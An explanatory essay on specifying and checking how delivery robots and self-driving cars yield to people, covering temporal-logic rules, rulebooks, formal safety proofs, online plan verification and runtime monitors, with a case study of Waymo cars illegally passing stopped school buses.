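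A planner can also account for people it can't see. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes one that includes the possibility of a hidden pedestrian in its estimate of what is on the road, so it can act before anyone emerges. Such a planner could slow down on streets that rule-writers didn't anticipate. But it may speed up again if it estimates that a child is very unlikely to be there, so it still needs a fixed maximum speed where a wrong estimate would do the most harm.

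## Specifying a deference policy and checking that the robot follows it

A deference policy might include the rule "do not enter the crossing while a person is in it or about to enter". Two engineers could watch the same encounter and disagree about whether the robot obeyed this rule, because one might take "about to enter" to mean walking toward the crossing and the other might take it to mean standing within 2 metres of it. The rule also doesn't cover what the robot should do if it is already halfway across when someone steps out.

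### From a sentence to a rule that a computer can check

Engineers can define "about to enter" with the worst-case test from the previous section: the woman counts as about to enter if she could reach the conflict zone, at an assumed top speed, before the robot would leave it. With the same 20-centimetre allowance, the condition is

her distance from the zone ≤ top speed × time the robot needs to clear the zone + 0.2 metres

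The rule also needs to allow for a robot that can no longer stop. It should do this by forbidding the robot to pass its last stopping point while someone is in the zone or about to enter. If the rule instead excused any robot that couldn't stop, a robot could always qualify by approaching quickly. If a person starts running after the robot has passed its last stopping point, the robot hasn't broken the rule, and a separate rule should cover how it gets out of the person's way.

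Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. In this notation, the rule is

G((S ∧ (P ∨ A)) → X S)

The symbols have these meanings:

- S: the robot is short of the zone and can still stop before it
- P: a person is in the zone
- A: a person is about to enter the zone
- G: at every step
- X: at the next step
- ∧, ∨ and →: "and", "or" and "if … then"

Whenever the robot can still stop before the zone and someone is in the zone or about to enter it, the robot must still be able to stop before the zone one step later.

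The table applies the rule to the original encounter, in which neither the robot nor the woman changes pace. Nobody except the robot is in the zone at any of these times, so P is always false.

| Time (s) | Can the robot still stop short? | Her distance from the zone (m) | "About to enter" limit, top speed 1.6 m/s (m) | "About to enter" limit, top speed 2 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 5.60 | 5.80 | 7.20 |
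| 0.6 | Yes | 4.76 | 4.84 | 6.00 |
| 1.2 | Yes | 3.92 | 3.88 | 4.80 |
| 1.8 | Yes | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.60 |
| 2.4 | No | 2.24 | 1.96 | 2.40 |

If her top speed is 1.6 metres per second, she is about to enter only at 0 and 0.6 seconds. The robot can still stop one step after each of those times, so it obeys the rule. If her top speed is 2 metres per second, she is about to enter at every step. The robot can still stop at 1.8 seconds but not one step later, at 2.4 seconds, so it breaks the rule.

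The distances also give a score, which is the margin from each limit. At 1.8 seconds she is 16 centimetres beyond the lower limit but 52 centimetres short of the higher one. A real check would use much shorter time steps, because a robot could break the rule and comply again within 0.6 seconds.

This definition also prevents the withdrawn yield described earlier. The robot needed 2.6 seconds to clear the zone, so if people can move at up to 2 metres per second, anyone within 5.4 metres would count as about to enter. The woman was 2 metres away. But if she has stopped to let the robot go, this definition will make it wait for her indefinitely.

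### Why a parked robot passes

A robot that never moves satisfies the rule because it can always stop short of the zone. The specification therefore also needs a progress requirement.

The simplest way to require that the robot cross is "F D", where F means "eventually" and D means that the robot has reached the far side. But no finite record can show that the robot has broken this requirement, because it might still cross later. A checkable requirement needs a deadline, and the robot can't be guaranteed to meet one if somebody might stand in the zone all day.

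*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by assuming that whoever is crossing keeps moving at some minimum speed. The deadline allows time for that person to get out of the way at that speed, and for the robot to notice and accelerate across. If the woman is 2 metres from the zone and walks at no less than half a metre per second, she is through it within 7 seconds. The robot then needs about 2.6 seconds, so 10 seconds is a reasonable deadline if nobody else arrives.

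If the person stops, the assumption fails and the deadline no longer applies. The engineers then need an explicit release condition, such as letting the robot creep forward after she has stood still for three seconds. The robot is then relying on a small forecast again, that she will keep standing still, so it should move slowly enough to stop if she doesn't.

### Ranking the rules

Staying out of people's way and meeting a deadline will sometimes conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled such conflicts with a rulebook, which is a set of rules with priorities among them. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies and rises with the seriousness of the violation.

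The score for breaking a speed limit could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. For a collision, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies. Under this rule, which Uber's test car in Tempe lacked, braking lowers the score even when a car can't avoid hitting someone.

If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two outcomes on the highest rule where their scores differ. Suppose the crossing robot ranks avoiding injury first, yielding second and punctuality third, and assumes a top speed of 2 metres per second. If neither going nor stopping injures anyone, the planner compares them on yielding. Going breaks that rule by 0.52 metres and stopping doesn't break it, so the robot stops, however late it is.

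A strict ranking can also make a robot freeze. If the top rule scores the probability of a collision, the robot would wait an hour to reduce that probability from two in a billion to one in a billion. Engineers can avoid this by scoring any probability below the break-even limit D/H as zero. But Censi and colleagues' rules score complete outcomes, including everyone else's movements, so the planner still has to forecast those movements to know how a plan will score.

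The order of the rules can also reflect a moral choice that people could dispute. In one example, a car has to hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, so the car hits the object. The same ranking would give less weight to avoiding a pedestrian who steps out illegally, although she would be hurt just as badly.

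A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules, so a regulator could fix the order of the most important ones and leave the rest to companies. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others preserves every preference the rulebook already had. Adding a rule higher up could change some of those preferences, so the company would have to recheck its old decisions.

### Proof before deployment

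A mathematical proof can cover every situation that fits a model, including those nobody thought to test. Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, to prove two properties of a robot moving among people or other obstacles.

The robot has passive safety if it is at rest whenever a collision occurs. To guarantee this, it may accelerate or choose a new path only if its distance from each person is greater than

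v²/2b + V × v/b + (A/b + 1) × (A × ε²/2 + ε × (v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate, A its maximum acceleration, V the person's top speed, and ε the longest time between the robot's decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the person can walk while the robot brakes. The last term allows for the robot speeding up until its next decision.

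Suppose the robot and the person both move at 1 metre per second, the robot accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and it decides every 0.05 seconds. The three terms are 0.50, 1.00 and 0.20 metres, so the robot needs 1.70 metres. The paper's worked examples give 0.61 metres for this case, which is the distance for a stationary obstacle. KeYmaera checked the formula but not the examples, and an engineer who copied the printed figure would leave just over a third of the required distance.

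Passive safety permits a robot to stop right in front of someone. The Serve robot that Mark Chaney's scooter ran into had already stopped, so that collision didn't violate passive safety. Passive friendly safety is stricter, because the robot must also leave the other person enough room to stop. It adds this to the distance:

V × τ + V²/2b_p

where τ is the person's reaction time and b_p is how quickly she can slow down. If she reacts in half a second and slows by 2 metres per second every second, the robot needs another 0.75 metres, or 2.45 in all. But the guarantee assumes that she notices the robot and tries to stop, which a blind pedestrian or someone reading a message may not do. A robot could also satisfy both properties while making everyone else wait for it, so neither is a substitute for a rule about who goes first.

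Both proofs assume that nobody moves faster than V, the sensors detect everyone who matters, and the brakes achieve at least b. If a person runs at 3 metres per second instead of walking at 1, the distance needed for passive safety grows from 1.70 to 3.90 metres. Mitsch and colleagues also prove versions that allow for weak brakes and for errors in measured position and speed.

Passive orientation safety is a standard for robots that can't see in every direction. The robot must be able to stop within the area it can see, but anyone who comes from outside that area is responsible for avoiding it. That may be reasonable for robots in marked lanes. If engineers applied it to people hidden by parked cars, a vehicle could hit a child like the one in Santa Monica and still meet the standard.

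### Checking each plan while driving

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that traffic situations vary too much for engineers to check them all beforehand. Their vehicle instead checks each new plan before using it. In outline, such a check works as follows:

1. The planner proposes a path by any method.
2. The checker calculates the reachable set of everyone nearby, under stated limits on their movement.
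3. It attaches an emergency manoeuvre, usually a stop, to the first part of the path.
4. If the path and the manoeuvre stay clear of the reachable sets, the vehicle drives the first part.
5. If not, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre from the last plan that passed.

Each accepted plan includes a safe way to end it, so a vehicle that starts with such a plan always has one, as long as the limits hold.

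The engineers have to specify where the robot is allowed to stop. At 1.8 seconds, the crossing robot is 30 centimetres from the zone. If it drives for another 0.2 seconds and then brakes, it stops with its front 23 centimetres inside the zone, about a second before the woman could get there moving at 2 metres per second. That stop satisfies passive safety but leaves the robot in her way. If the checker accepts only stops outside the zone, it rejects this plan, and the robot brakes at 1.8 seconds and stops 7 centimetres short of the zone.

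The method's usefulness depends on what limits it assumes on other people's movements. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that a car in dense traffic would expect a collision every few seconds if it assumed that every other driver wanted to hit it. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* therefore aims for "legal safety", meaning the vehicle never causes an accident as long as others obey traffic rules. Pedestrians often break those rules, and a checker that assumed they never did could fail to account for a child who runs into the road mid-block.

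Checking plans is especially useful when a neural network or language model makes the decisions, because engineers don't have to prove anything about the model itself. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model chooses driving actions. For an action such as following the vehicle in front, the system calculates which positions the car could reach, then removes those that would lead to a collision or break the safe-distance rule. In parallel, it calculates emergency maneuvers that each end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. The system uses forecasts of what others will probably do to plan around them, but relies on reachable sets for safety. The safety guarantee holds only for behavior that fits the assumed traffic rules.

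*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each part of the software that can control the car to supply both a planned path and an emergency one. A verifier checks whether the emergency path avoids everywhere that others could be in the worst case. CoCoNav's separate check uses smaller conformal circles instead, so the robot can keep moving in tighter spaces, but the check's guarantee is only a long-run average.

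None of these checks can protect someone the sensors have missed. If a learned planner proposes many unsafe paths, the checker may keep stopping the robot, so a company should record how often the checker rejects a plan. A high rejection rate in a new neighbourhood could be an early sign that the planner doesn't suit the people there.

### Testing and monitoring

Tests with people can reveal failures that a model leaves out. Pirk, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, designed five short encounters that other laboratories can repeat:

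- **Frontal approach:** the robot should move aside early.
- **Intersection, person keeps walking:** the robot should stop completely and wait until she is out of sight.
- **Intersection, person waves it on:** both stop, and the robot should go when she gestures.
- **Narrow doorway:** whoever arrives first should go first.
- **Blind corner:** the robot should anticipate someone coming round the corner, or yield after they meet.

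Participants rated the robot immediately after each encounter. In one blind-corner run, the robot drove onto a participant's foot. An observer would hardly have noticed, but the participant strongly agreed that the robot had nearly collided with them head-on. Contact sensors or participants' reports can catch this kind of failure when video doesn't.

In the frontal approach, a standard planner averaged 2.2 out of 5 on its own and 4.3 with guidance from a neural network. But the team had trained the network on 300 demonstrations of that same encounter, so the result doesn't show how well the guided planner would do at a doorway. The team also told participants that the robot should yield, which a stranger on a sidewalk wouldn't know.

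Pirk and colleagues found that batches of up to 30 runs gave consistent ratings. But by the 3/n rule, 30 runs without a collision show that the collision rate is probably below about 10%. Showing that it is probably below one in a thousand would take 3,000 runs without a collision, or about 50 hours if each run and its questionnaire take about a minute. Simulation is much faster but less realistic. Engineers can apply the same temporal-logic rule to physical tests, simulations and recordings from the street, so that all three use the same criterion for passing.

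Run-time monitors continue the checking after deployment. Mitsch and colleagues use a method called ModelPlex to derive a monitor from their proof. The monitor checks whether the change between successive measurements is possible under the model. If someone moves faster than V, for example, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping. But the robot chose its distance on the assumption that nobody would move faster than V. If a person is running at 3 metres per second from 1.8 metres away, she can reach the robot in 0.6 seconds, while the robot needs one second to stop.

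A monitor can also warn that the robot is about to break a rule. It forecasts the score, subtracts an allowance for past forecast errors and raises an alarm if the result is negative. With the 0.78-metre conformal radius as the allowance, the alarm at the crossing would sound in time for the robot to yield. Engineers can guard against a distribution shift by enlarging the allowance, as robust conformal methods do, or by adding a monitor like Guo and Su's, which detects changes in the pattern of errors.

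### Waymo and the school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and must remain stopped. For a car that has stopped, the rule takes one line:

G((H ∧ B) → X H)

H means the car is holding still, and B means the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly in late 2025, often after stopping correctly.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside a school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down its other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Claims Journal describes an Austin incident in which a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

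Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, it widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that were yielding to a bus then calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear a path.

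So the cars broke a rule because of a forecast, when the rule should have applied whatever they forecast. The software already had the feature for priority vehicles, but the feature didn't cause this behavior until the predictions changed. A company that had checked the stopping rule before September would have had to check it again, even though nobody had edited the rule. In rulebook terms, Waymo's fix ranked staying still for a bus above keeping out of other vehicles' way.

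Waymo installed the fix on all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. But the Austin school district counted five more violations between Waymo's November 5 letter and the district's November 20 memo. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo disagreed.

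Waymo says it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The school district had counted 20 illegal passes by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News.

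One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a car that learned from the surrounding traffic would have learned to pass stopped school buses illegally.

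If the car accepted that answer, its software treated B as false, and by that value the car obeyed the rule. A monitor that used the same value of B would have found nothing wrong. But the bus's cameras record vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out. A company therefore has to check some encounters against evidence that doesn't come from the software it is testing. It could also require the car to stay put whenever its sensor data conflicts with the remote assistant's answer.

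NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on November 6, 2026, to find out why the violations had continued and whether the fix was adequate. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after the date Waymo said it had completed the update.

This shows that the fix didn't end the violations, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year had passed since the fix. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the twelve months after it, most would have come after it, even though the monthly rate fell by 75%. A proper comparison would also need the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period. NHTSA has kept its total incident count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo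 School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo told reporters that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

The rule was easy to write, but whether the cars obeyed it depended on their predictions, how another rule was ranked, how the bus's signals were read, and a person in Michigan. Waymo's fix addressed the cause its engineers had found, and the company validated it before deploying it. To show that the cars now obeyed the rule, Waymo would also have had to test the other ways a stopped car could start moving too soon.

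### What the specification has to record

A usable specification states these conditions in enough detail for someone outside the company to dispute them. The entries below are examples, not values from a standard.

| What to record | Robot at the crossing | Car at a stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about people | They approach at no more than 2 m/s, and some can't see or hear the robot | Children may run out from either side of the bus |
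| Trigger | Someone is in the zone or could reach it before the robot leaves | Red lights are flashing, the stop arm is out, or the car can't tell |
| Release condition | Nobody is in the zone or about to enter, or the person has stood still for three seconds | The lights are off and the arm is in, whatever the car predicts that the bus will do |
| Fallback | Stop short of the zone, or leave it if already inside | Stay still and ask for help |
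| Evidence | Proof of the stopping distance, staged encounters with runners, and street recordings | Staged stops with every signal combination, and footage from bus cameras |

Writing the assumptions down makes their drawbacks easier to see. Assuming that people move at no more than 2 metres per second excludes runners. If the engineers raise the limit to 5, the robot has to yield to anyone within 8.7 metres of the zone, instead of 3.6, when it reaches its last stopping point. They may decide to use the higher limit only beside a running track or a school, and the specification should then identify those places.

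The company should also record which version of the software produced each piece of evidence. After it changes detection, forecasting or the instructions for remote assistants, it should repeat the tests for every rule that the change could affect, including rules it hasn't edited.
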